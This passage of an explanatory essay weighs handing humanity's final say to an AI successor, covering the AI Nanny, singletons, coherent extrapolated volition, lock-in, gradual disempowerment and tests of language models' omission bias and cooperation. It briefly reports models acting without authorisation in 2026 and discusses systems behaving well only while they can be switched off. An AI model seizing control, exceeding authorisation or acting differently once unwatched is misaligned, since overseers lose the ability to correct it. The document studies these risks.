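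But a machine that controls the world's robots could still do enormous harm if it misunderstood "a large majority would oppose". Goertzel would also give it the goal of staying open to the suggestion that it had misread its goals, though he admits that it might misread that goal too.

Goertzel's AI Nanny would also have to give up control within 200 years, handing it to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people. This temporary arrangement could last indefinitely, because he suggests launching the AI Nanny again for another couple of centuries if nobody has worked out by then how to make such an AI safe.

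### Advanced AI as protection against other dangers

Bostrom and Ord argue more broadly that advanced AI would lower other existential risks if it were well aligned, meaning it pursued the goals its designers or users intended. For example, it might design a vaccine within days of an outbreak. Torres (2016), in *Top Three Strategies for Avoiding an Existential Risk*, adds that a superintelligence might detect dangers that humans can't conceive of.

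If this is right, the order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose that advanced AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe no matter when people build it, and that engineered pathogens carry a 5% risk unless an aligned AI is already there to defend against them. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both is 90%. If the pathogens come first, the chance is 95% of 90%, or 85.5%. But the advantage of building AI first disappears if waiting would let researchers cut the risk from AI to about 5%.

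In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which technologies will turn out safer. They also criticise Ord for recommending research on aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping a technology that he considers the largest source of existential risk. The two policies are compatible, since alignment research would also be useful during a delay.

### The argument these proposals share

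Torres compares humanity to children playing with flamethrowers, who need either a parent to watch over them or to grow up. Put more fully, the argument for a handover is:

1. Human failings make an existential catastrophe likely in the long run, and people won't overcome them soon enough.
2. A successor could lack those failings.
3. With the final say, it would prevent catastrophes that people would not.
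4. People should therefore give it the final say.

The second premise is plausible for particular failings. A machine can multiply survival chances correctly, and a world government has no rival states to fear. But a successor could lack every human failing and still have failings of its own. Torres describes a "clumsy fingers" problem, in which a well-meaning superintelligence destroys humanity by accident. Humans are the most intelligent species on Earth, yet they created most of the dangers that now worry them, so intelligence does not guarantee avoiding disastrous mistakes.

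The argument also depends on the unstated premise that people can create a successor of the right kind and know that they have done so.

### Fallible people would choose the successor

The people whose judgement is in doubt would have to write the successor's goals or constitution, test the successor and decide whether it was ready. They might be as overconfident as the national security officials in Friedman's study, and they might be unable to correct a mistake. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to his own scenario in which somebody notices a fatal flaw soon after the AI Nanny's launch, when nobody can undo it.

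When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models acted without authorisation in 2026, the companies could respond because the models didn't have the final say over anything.

Supporters of a handover can reply that one well-prepared decision may be easier than endless vigilance. Under human control, thousands of governments and laboratories must avoid a fatal mistake for centuries, including during wars and under bad leaders. A handover could take place in a calm period, after years of work by the best available people. They could insist on several independent arguments for its safety, as Giddings and Mangano offered for the Large Hadron Collider.

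This is a good reply if preparation produces the right evidence. Giddings and Mangano could look at stars that had survived natural collisions for billions of years, but people can test a successor only before it has the final say. A system that behaves well while people can switch it off may behave differently once they can't, and no earlier test can fully reproduce that change.

Experts disagree about how much people could learn as AI develops. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract and compare podcast guests' arguments. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expected gradual development, with countermeasures appearing as problems arose. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought that nobody could guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI and that there would be no second chance. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about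 the current state of the technology, but they disagreed about how fast AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. If LeCun is right, people could correct many early systems before trusting a later one. They would then be better prepared for a handover, though it would still be hard to reverse.

### Comparing the options over ten centuries

Bostrom distinguishes a state risk, which accumulates for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from a step risk, which comes from moving to a different situation. A handover replaces the state risk of human control with a step risk, followed by whatever state risk remains under the successor.

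Let $r$ be the per-century risk under human control, $q$ the chance that the handover itself causes an existential catastrophe, and $s$ the per-century risk after a successful handover. The chances of surviving $n$ centuries are

$$S_{\text{human}} = (1-r)^n, \qquad S_{\text{handover}} = (1-q)(1-s)^n$$

If people wait one century first, and this changes the chance of failure to $q'$, the chance becomes

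$$S_{\text{wait}} = (1-r)(1-q')(1-s)^{n-1}$$

The table uses invented numbers: an immediate handover fails 30% of the time, waiting a century reduces this to 10%, and the risk after a successful handover is 0.1% per century.

| Option | Survival over ten centuries if human control carries a 10% risk per century | If it carries a 2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Human control throughout | 35% | 82% |
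| Immediate handover | 69% | 69% |
| Handover after one century | 80% | 87% |

An immediate handover doubles the chance of survival in one case and lowers it in the other. It is better than permanent human control only if

$$q < 1-\left(\frac{1-r}{1-s}\right)^n$$

If human control carries a 10% risk per century, a handover is worth making when its chance of failure is below about 65%. If the risk is 2%, the limit is about 17%. If the handover has a 30% chance of failure, it is better only when human control carries a risk above about 3.6% per century.

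The length of the period also matters. At a 2% risk, human control is well ahead after ten centuries, but after twenty the immediate handover is slightly ahead, by 69% to 67%. Human control loses its lead because its risk keeps accumulating, while the handover's main risk occurs only once.

Waiting one century is better than acting now if

$$(1-r)(1-q') > (1-q)(1-s)$$

At a 10% risk, waiting a century is justified only if it cuts the chance of failure from 30% to below about 22%. A second century would be much harder to justify, because it would have to cut the chance from 10% to below 0.1%. At a 2% risk, a cut from 10% to about 8% would be enough. Reducing ordinary dangers therefore gives people more time to prepare a handover and makes one less necessary.

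### What the comparison leaves out

$r$ and $q$ can vary separately in the formulas, but they probably share causes. If the carelessness that produces a 10% risk per century also gives the handover a 70% chance of failure, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 30% with the handover and 35% without it. People who are very pessimistic about human judgement have the most to gain from a good successor, but also the most reason to doubt that humans will produce one.

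Human control may also become safer. If its risk of catastrophe started at 10% and halved every century, keeping control would be slightly safer than waiting a century and then handing it over. The case for a handover therefore depends on the risk under human control staying high, not just being high now.

Nobody has measured the chance that a handover would fail. Ord's estimate of AI risk covers AI development in general, not a deliberate, carefully prepared transfer of authority. In the model, a handover is either an immediate catastrophe or a success, but a successor could go wrong slowly. Even a "success" in the model might be an oppressive world, or one in which humanity survives without its values.

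### Tyranny and single points of failure

A world authority, which Bostrom calls a singleton, could turn tyrannical long after a successful start. "If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad," he writes. A badly governed country today may lose people to its neighbours, learn from their success or fall behind until its rulers have to change course. A world authority would have no neighbours to prompt such changes, and surveillance could help its rulers detect every rebellion early. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough security technology might last for ever.

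This could easily outweigh the benefits. Suppose the authority has a 1% chance per decade of coming under the control of a group that can never be removed and ruins humanity's future. The risk is then almost 10% per century, nearly the same as under human control in the pessimistic case. Adding the 30% chance that the handover fails at the start reduces the chance of survival over ten centuries to about 26%, compared with 35% if people had kept control.

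Designers could try to reduce the danger. In Bostrom's surveillance example, AI and human overseers watch the officers. He also suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies so people could still compare different ways of living. But these safeguards would work only as long as the authority chose to keep them or could not remove them.

### Response risk

Cremer and Kemp use "response risk" for the danger that measures against a threat will themselves do harm. They particularly worry about emergency powers, which governments often keep after the emergency has passed. Forty-five days after the attacks of September 2001, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly extended the government's powers of detention. The threat of sudden nuclear war also led the country to give the president alone the power to order a nuclear attack. A government could use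 an even greater threat, such as human extinction, to justify almost anything.

They cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the disaster's size and severity. It is hard to tell from this comparison whether the powers caused the deaths, since governments may use more of them when a disaster is worse in ways the researchers didn't measure.

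Cremer and Kemp also question whether surveillance would work. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The organisations most able to create existential risks, such as armed forces and large technology companies, are often the ones that would run the surveillance.

They would rather ban some dangerous technologies and let citizens deliberate about which risks to accept. They cite the 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification as a precedent, since it seems to have curtailed research on it. They also say the public is more cautious than governments and shows little support for using nuclear weapons. That claim doesn't fit well with Sagan and Valentino's finding of support for bombing an Iranian city. Democratic control may still prevent many abuses, but it isn't a dependable safeguard against mass killing.

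Refusing a handover also has risks. Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton can sometimes be as costly and dangerous as trying to create one by force.

### Racing to hand over

The option of waiting a century exists only if everyone able to act waits. Suppose a government thinks that its own handover would have a 30% chance of failing now and 10% in a century. It also sees a 40% chance that a careless rival will act first if it waits, with a 60% chance of failure. Treating the rival's handover as immediate, for simplicity, the chance of surviving ten centuries if the government waits is

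$$0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.40 \approx 0.64$$

Acting now gives a 69% chance, so the government acts, although everyone would have an 80% chance if it and its rivals all waited. Each rival may also think it is the careful one and reason the same way. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because the builder most confident in its own successor decides for everyone.

Goertzel sees two ways to install an AI Nanny. Either one party does it without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments cooperate more closely than they do today. He favours an open, international and democratic process, partly because people would otherwise suspect the developers of building in a secret command that made the machine obey only them. But governments able to run such a process would already have solved much of the coordination problem the AI Nanny is supposed to solve.

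States might cooperate only after a disaster. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Another terrible war might persuade states to accept a world authority, but nobody could rely on it being survivable.

### Advice and authority that people can withdraw

People can use AI without giving it the final say. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends AI assistants that help decision-makers understand fast-moving situations and avoid catastrophic choices. It also suggests that automated negotiation could help companies and countries find alternatives to racing and commit to them. Other tools would address specific dangers.

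Such tools could correct some weaknesses found in experiments. An adviser could calculate how different budgets would affect the total chance of survival, a calculation that volunteers did badly. A forecasting system could build a record on short-term questions, though nobody could score its forecasts of extinction. An AI inspector could examine a laboratory's confidential data and report only whether the laboratory had broken a treaty. This might answer the American objection to inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, provided every government trusted the inspector.

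Some protection doesn't need a powerful AI. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. This would make dangerous viruses harder to build and would not require everyone to wear a camera.

Partial delegation has the great advantage that people can learn from its failures. If an adviser misses an outbreak, they can investigate why and replace the adviser. But better advice doesn't remove people's reasons for ignoring it. In the pessimistic case, advice would have to cut the risk under human control from 10% to about 3.6% per century to be as safe over ten centuries as the immediate handover.

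Authority can also become hard to withdraw without anyone intending it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that delegation alone doesn't permanently disempower people, because they may still have effective decision rights, other systems to turn to, and institutions able to change the arrangement. But these can disappear gradually as people come to depend on the system. A health ministry that has left outbreak detection to an AI for thirty years may have the legal right to switch it off but no staff who can do the work.

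Speed can also reduce human control. If a missile-warning system recommends a response and leaves an officer ten seconds to object, the officer has very little real control. To keep the final say, people would need enough time to check the advice, a second system from a different developer, and regular practice at working without either system. All of this costs money, and a government under pressure might cut the funding.

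Authority that can be withdrawn is also weakest when the people in charge behave badly. A government could dismiss an AI inspector that obstructed it, much as Israel's parliament abolished its commission for future generations. A treaty could require a year's notice before any state withdrew the inspector's authority. That would stop a government from dismissing the inspector in the middle of a dispute, but it would also keep a faulty inspector in place for that year.

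## Arguments about whether a successor would preserve human values

A successor could keep people alive for ten centuries, which is all that the survival comparison counts, and still give them a future that hardly anyone alive today would choose. Most writers on the subject therefore want a successor to preserve human values as well. They mean at least four different things by this:

- keeping the values that people hold now
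- keeping a process through which people can revise their values, such as free argument and elections
- keeping humans in charge, whatever they come to value
- passing human values on to descendants who aren't human

Suppose that in 2040 an AI system takes over law enforcement everywhere and enforces that year's laws forever, including laws that allow factory farming. It preserves the values of 2040 perfectly. But if people in 2140 decide that factory farming is monstrous, they can't ban it, so they have lost both control and the means of revising their values. If people had stayed in charge, they could have banned factory farming, but they could also have brought back slavery.

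### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for giving an AI a process instead of a fixed list of values comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he wrongly thinks the diamond is there. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this sense his "volition". A superintelligent AI would work out the volition of all humankind, roughly as follows:

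1. It models the mind of each living person in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together.
3. It estimates how far to trust each prediction. A prediction deserves less weight if it could easily have come out differently, if the person's wishes contradict one another, or if the person today would find the result incomprehensible.
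4. It looks for wishes that these improved people strongly share, and acts only on those.
5. If they would want a different procedure, or no such AI at all, it replaces itself or shuts down.

If the system finds no shared wishes, it must stop visibly rather than guess. Yudkowsky wanted it to require less agreement to prevent an outcome than to cause one. A strong, consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might also outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%. Within days he decided that such rules should be optional, because people who have to compromise on everything can hardly agree to stop compromising.

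Yudkowsky believes that humanity would stay in charge under this procedure, since the AI would follow people's own wishes and give way to direct voting as they grew wiser. Until then, however, the AI could overrule their actual votes, and they could not easily check its prediction of what their wiser selves would want. Yudkowsky says that a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, but he thinks different precautions apply to an AI, which could predict people far better than a friend can.

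### Whose wishes count, and whether they agree

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must decide in advance whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because its answer will depend on whom it asks first, just as women's right to vote in the United States first depended on the votes of men.

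Yudkowsky would start with everyone now alive and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. He defends this by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He wouldn't want them to consult only people who shared their religion, so he can't consult only people like himself. Future generations, however, would count only as far as living people cared about them. He admits that a selfish 80% might vote to exclude the other 20%, but he refuses to prevent this with a bill of rights because he expects he would get at least three rights in ten wrong.

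Combining the views is difficult even if everyone's wishes are clear. Imagine three equal groups who rank three kinds of society:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equality | Liberty | Tradition |
| B | Liberty | Tradition | Equality |
| C | Tradition | Equality | Liberty |

Two-thirds of a population can prefer equality to liberty while two-thirds prefer liberty to tradition and two-thirds prefer tradition to equality. Whichever value an AI successor puts first, a majority would prefer one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785, and a more intelligent AI couldn't remove it without changing people's rankings.

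People could also manipulate a society's values beforehand to bias an AI that learns from those values, as Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. For example, a government could spend twenty years teaching children to revere its leader. Yudkowsky's procedure might correct false beliefs about the leader but keep a loyalty that people were glad to have.

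He expects better knowledge and clearer thinking to remove many disagreements. He also thinks goodwill adds up across groups while hatreds cancel out, because two peoples who hate each other want opposite things. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that ideal reasoners would converge on one ethics. It points out that real disagreements often persist despite more education, information and time to think. The paper favors having AI systems follow the norms of the community they work in, with many overlapping authorities to manage conflicts.

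Their evidence concerns ordinary people, so it can't show what people with vastly better minds would conclude. But nobody has evidence that such people would agree either. Leibo and colleagues' alternative also needs some agreement, at least on the courts and procedures that settle disputes, though they point out that people may accept these out of self-interest or habit. This kind of agreement is less demanding, and some societies have sustained it for long periods.

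### Who checks the result

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no before anyone made the AI irreversible. The judge's reaction would be hard to interpret. Yudkowsky thinks even a very good future would contain something to horrify us, just as an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage.

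Suppose that good and bad futures are equally likely, and that the judge would be shocked by 90% of the bad ones and 60% of the good ones. Her shock would then raise the chance that a future is bad from 50% to only 60%. If she rejected every future that shocked her, she would reject most of the good ones, but she would be no safeguard if she ignored her shock. Yudkowsky would allow the designers about three attempts, because people who kept trying until they liked the answer would be choosing the future themselves.

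Nobody has built anything like this procedure, and in 2004 Yudkowsky thought that making an AI reliably pursue any chosen goal was harder than choosing the goal. Some researchers have become more hopeful about part of the problem. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, the AI researcher known as davidad says that the systems of 2026 understand human values well enough to make a good outcome likely, though they would not yet be flawless overseers. But a system can understand human values without acting on them.

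### The long reflection

People could take the time to reach their own conclusions instead of asking a machine to predict them. Ord proposes that once humanity has achieved existential security, it should put off irreversible projects, such as settling other star systems, while it works out what is worth doing. He calls this the long reflection and suggests it might last centuries or more. The philosopher William MacAskill has mentioned perhaps a million years.

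The 2026 essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues for such a reflection by pointing out that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have spread slavery across the galaxy. It also describes two theories that can give opposite answers about whether a future is good. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, so a future with a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1, is worth plus one trillion. A critical-level view first subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare, so with a threshold of 2, the same future is worth minus one trillion.

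The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would be worse than the irreversible changes it is meant to prevent. In Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, and in the passages that *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes, he argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices about work, family and technology add up within decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a far more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static society and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could block it for ever.

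Supporters reply that they don't want to freeze society. *For A Deep Reflection* would delay only decisions on a cosmic scale, and expects AI to do more thinking in a few years than people could in a thousand. This answers the charge of stagnation well. The delay would still need a strong authority, because a single country that sent settlers into space could end it for everyone, but monitoring rocket launches is much less intrusive than controlling how people live.

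The faster version depends on how much of moral progress consists of thinking. In a November 2026 Forethought article, Stefan Torges argues that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". This could be true of some questions. In a minute, an AI can summarise every argument about having children, but people may need decades to find out what a society with very few children is like. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* adds that errors accumulate when people reason without testing their conclusions, as they can in a long safety argument for a collider.

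EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports an objection by Hanson and Felix Stocker that people could hardly achieve existential security without first making irreversible decisions about world government, human enhancement and space, the same decisions they were supposed to reflect on. *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that flaws in humans themselves are a deeper problem than a lack of time to think. If people have the weaknesses that Persson and Savulescu describe, a long reflection might only make them more confident in their mistakes.

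### How lock-in could work

Lock-in means fixing values or institutions so that later generations cannot change them. No ruler has managed this for long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (*AGI and Lock-in*, 2022) attribute the instability of past regimes to causes such as foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and changes in technology or society that favoured new values. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, could remove these causes. Institutions built on it might then pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years.

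To keep pursuing the same goals, an institution would need to preserve them, carry them out faithfully and prevent anyone from disrupting it. Human founders die, and their successors reinterpret what they wrote. A digital system could store the institution's goals exactly, along with an AI that understood them and could rule on new cases, like a constitutional court whose judges never changed. Other AI systems could do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so the institution would not depend on people who might rebel. If it controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign power to overthrow it.

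Storage is the easiest part. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of its goals in different places, each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and guards replace lost copies every January. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

and over a billion years it is still only about one in a hundred billion. A war or a design flaw could destroy every copy at once, so the real danger comes from shared causes.

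Holden Karnofsky's argument that this may be the most important century in history relies on lock-in, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls it one of the weakest parts of the argument and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". To achieve lock-in, an institution would have to solve problems its founders had not imagined without changing its goals, and nobody has tested a system for even a century. Lock-in would matter even if it lasted far less than a billion years, since a dictatorship that lasted ten thousand years would rule some 400 generations.

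The same methods could lock in good values or bad ones. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would weaken its protection of human dignity, and few people regret this small attempt at lock-in. A permanent ban on torture might also be worth having. But many people in the past were equally sure of beliefs that we now find appalling, and a machine built in 1700 to permanently enforce the prevailing opinions of the day would still be enforcing slavery. In February 2026, MacAskill told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses risks making errors we can't yet see permanent.

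Locking in a process for revision avoids some of this danger, though somebody still has to decide who takes part and how large a majority they need. Designers could keep any permanent rule narrow, protecting elections and free speech, for example, but leaving everything else open to change. Even a narrow rule would do harm if it stopped people from adopting a better process they discovered later.

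### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone deciding on a handover. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Workers can strike, taxpayers and soldiers can demand a say in government, and ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. If AI takes over these roles, people lose much of this influence, even if no AI system rebels.

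The process could start in the economy. Once AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Wages fall as a share of income, so people's spending has less effect on what companies produce. Governments in rich countries get about half their revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of which come from wages. A government that could fund itself with taxes from AI companies, and use AI for policing and defence, would have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI systems could also produce most of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what citizens want.

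Each change makes the others harder to resist. Rich companies can lobby for laws that suit them, and people who get their opinions from those companies' products may not object. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which would be an existential catastrophe even if it happened peacefully.

One possible reply is that people will own the AI systems and can live on the profits. However, many people own little, and the value of property depends on the state's willingness to protect it. Another reply is that well-aligned AI systems would warn people and help them organise. They might, but an AI can be aligned with its user without being aligned with humanity. For example, an AI that faithfully serves a company's director will help her replace her staff.

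After companies struck oil in Norway in 1969, the country stayed democratic and saved much of the oil money for its citizens. It had strong institutions before the oil arrived, so countries that established people's rights before AI replaced most workers might do equally well. But Norway still needed its citizens to do most of its work and defend it. No country has yet managed without its people, so historical evidence can't show how well democratic institutions would survive if one did.

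### Accepting non-human heirs

Some people think machines eventually taking humanity's place would be no tragedy. The roboticist Hans Moravec called these machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. They would begin with human knowledge and culture, as children do, and he thought people should help them, then step aside when people had nothing more to contribute. On this view, civilization continues through its machines, which could also survive in places where people can't.

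Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), argues that succession is inevitable. He reasons that no authority can make all of humanity agree to stop AI research, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and exceed the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. He therefore wants people to prepare for succession and welcome it. But even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to welcome it, and people might still be able to influence when it happens and what the successors are like.

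Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He thinks it should be conscious and able to keep discovering new kinds of value. His standard rules out handing the world to whichever system is the most powerful.

The most direct objection is that even a valuable successor would not entitle anyone to sacrifice the eight billion people alive now, who have plans, families and rights. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, but they don't expect to be pushed aside as soon as the children become more capable. The objection is weaker if succession takes centuries and nobody dies early. Many people who think extinction is bad mainly because of the deaths might then have little objection, though others would still mind that humanity had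 ended.

The heirs might also have no experiences at all. A system trained on human writing can describe joy or grief convincingly whether or not it feels anything, so what it says about itself is poor evidence that it is conscious. If the heirs weren't conscious, the result would be the future Bostrom fears, with great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. People can wait until they understand consciousness better and still create heirs later, but if they hand over control too soon, there may be nobody left to notice the mistake. This seems a strong reason not to hurry, even for someone who accepts Faggella's goal.

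Even if Greaves is right that replacement need not be a catastrophe, a good future may preserve very little. Moravec's machines would at least inherit human culture, but Faggella's successor might develop values that no human would recognise. It could therefore be worthy by his standard without preserving human values in any of the four senses.

Hanson objects that people who worry about AI treat it as alien and want too much control over the values of the future. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, finds parts of this criticism implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. Someone who tried to dictate all their grandchildren's opinions would be a tyrant. But we usually trust grandchildren to turn out all right because they share our needs and grow up among people who love them, and neither is necessarily true of a machine.

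### Values change without a successor

Human values change even when humans stay in charge. In 1958, 4% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriages between black and white people, and by 2021 the figure was 94%. Most people now call this progress, but many Americans in 1958 would have seen it as a loss of their values.

Hanson argues that change of this kind has become dangerous. In the past, the world had many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Today cultures are fewer and more similar, seldom die out, and change faster, so harmful customs can spread widely before anything stops them. He calls this cultural drift, and his main example is falling birth rates. South Korea's 2024 rate was about 0.75 children per woman. If it stayed there, each generation would be little more than a third as large as the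 one before.

Hanson's argument doesn't show that values in general are getting worse. A cruel custom can spread because it helps a group grow or conquer, so selection among cultures is a poor guide to which values deserve to survive. Low birth rates may also be reversible, since groups that have more children make up a growing share of the population. But the argument is a reason not to assume that human control is the safe option for anyone who wants to preserve today's values.

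In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for Forethought, MacAskill argues that survival is also far from enough for a good future. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the possible value, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival to 90% increases this to 9%, while doubling what survivors achieve increases it to 16%. He thinks survivors may well achieve only a small share of the possible value, because a society can get most things right and still lose most of that value through one moral mistake, such as mistreating huge numbers of digital minds. He also doubts that people would discover and correct such mistakes if left alone.

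MacAskill and Assadi (2026) conclude in *Beyond existential risk* that people can improve the long-term future in ways other than preventing existential catastrophe, such as by influencing which values and institutions become locked in. Their conclusion is a reason to care about the terms of any handover, but it isn't an argument for making one soon. MacAskill prefers to aim for "viatopia", a condition in which society hasn't settled on an ideal future but can steer towards a very good one.

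If values drift while humans remain in control, later people can still oppose the change, which they could not do if a successor had locked in an error. This advantage of human control shrinks if the whole world drifts in the same direction and nobody remembers the alternatives. A successor could preserve alternatives by protecting societies that chose to live differently, as Bostrom suggests. It would then have to decide whether a society that denied its children any knowledge of the outside world was a valuable alternative or was imprisoning them.

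## Tests of AI systems on the same kinds of decision

Nobody can test Goertzel's AI Nanny or Faggella's worthy successor, because neither exists. But researchers have given existing AI systems some of the decisions that people get wrong. Most of these systems are language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Poor results are a reason not to rely on such a system to protect humanity, although good results wouldn't show that it could.

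### Omission bias

Persson and Savulescu pointed out that people feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow. Psychologists call the resulting preference for doing nothing omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models had a stronger omission bias than people.

One study gave the same 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing, to 285 Americans and several language models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than the human participants, even when acting might have helped more of those affected.

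A second study, with 474 new participants, found that most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards answering "no". If a model answers "no" to both "Should I report it?" and "Should I keep quiet?", its advice depends on the wording of the question rather than on the wrongdoing. A third study used everyday quarrels from the website Reddit. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

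Cheung and colleagues then compared several versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version that had gone through chatbot training showed both biases. Neither bias appeared in a version without that training or in one that researchers had trained on psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably come from rewarding a chatbot for answers that people rate highly. This complicates plans to hand decisions to AI, because developers seem to have added a fault by accident while trying to make the models behave well.

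In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including newer ones, on 218 dilemmas. Each dilemma has two versions with the same possible outcomes. In one dilemma, a deer is badly injured. In the first version, your friend will put it out of its misery if you ask him to. In the second, he will do so unless you stop him. Someone who wants the deer put down should say yes to asking him and no to stopping him. A model that says no both times prefers inaction whatever happens to the deer. The table shows eight of the 13 models.

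| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, smaller | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, larger | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, smaller | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, larger | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

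In each of the three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model showed less omission bias. But GPT-4o, which Cheung and colleagues had also tested, did well here, so the size of the bias seems to depend a lot on the dilemmas. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas likely to reveal the bias, and their eight main models chose inaction twice in 30% of these on average, compared with 17% in a random sample of all the dilemmas the researchers had prepared. They didn't give the dilemmas to people, so we can't tell whether the newer models are still worse than humans.

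Asking the models to reason step by step cut average omission bias from 30% to 14%, but the share of dilemmas in which they intervened both times rose from 6% to 14%. Some of the improvement therefore came from replacing one bias with its opposite. Asking them to imagine the reversed situation first raised omission bias to 57%.

Two models from the same company can also give very different answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports results from the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person and saving several. Asked 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever, OpenAI's GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and its o1-mini 99.2%.

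It isn't obvious that a successor should be free of omission bias. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice, and a reluctance to act would be welcome in a system that could launch missiles or publish instructions for making a virus. But inaction isn't always safe. If missiles will launch automatically unless somebody cancels the order, a system biased toward inaction will let them launch.

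### Sharing a limited resource

Cheung and colleagues also gave their models and participants nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models' answers were more altruistic than the people's. But the models gave up nothing by recommending generosity. Surveys in which people say the world should spend more on preventing extinction have the same weakness.

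Simulations in which AI agents must limit their own consumption are a better test. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti and colleagues, introduced one called GovSim. Five agents share a resource, such as a lake full of fish, and decide each month how much to take. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that all five run on the same language model. If the lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish and whatever is left doubles every month, the agents can take a total of 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, but the fish run out if they regularly take more.

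All but the most powerful AI models failed to sustain a shared resource, and the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of its runs. The AI agents failed even though they had more to gain from restraint than the people in Hauser and colleagues' intergenerational game. They needed the same lake the following month, while the people who emptied the pool in that game lost nothing by it.

Communication helped the agents a great deal, as it helps people. The researchers also tried telling each agent, in its instructions, how much the group could safely take and what would happen if everyone took more. This information is useful for managing a lake, but for most existential risks nobody knows the safe amount.

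These models date from 2024, and researchers have since turned to the rules under which agents cooperate. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in GovSim and cites recent work on penalties, reputation and elected leaders. These topics suggest that AI agents, like people, often need institutions to cooperate.

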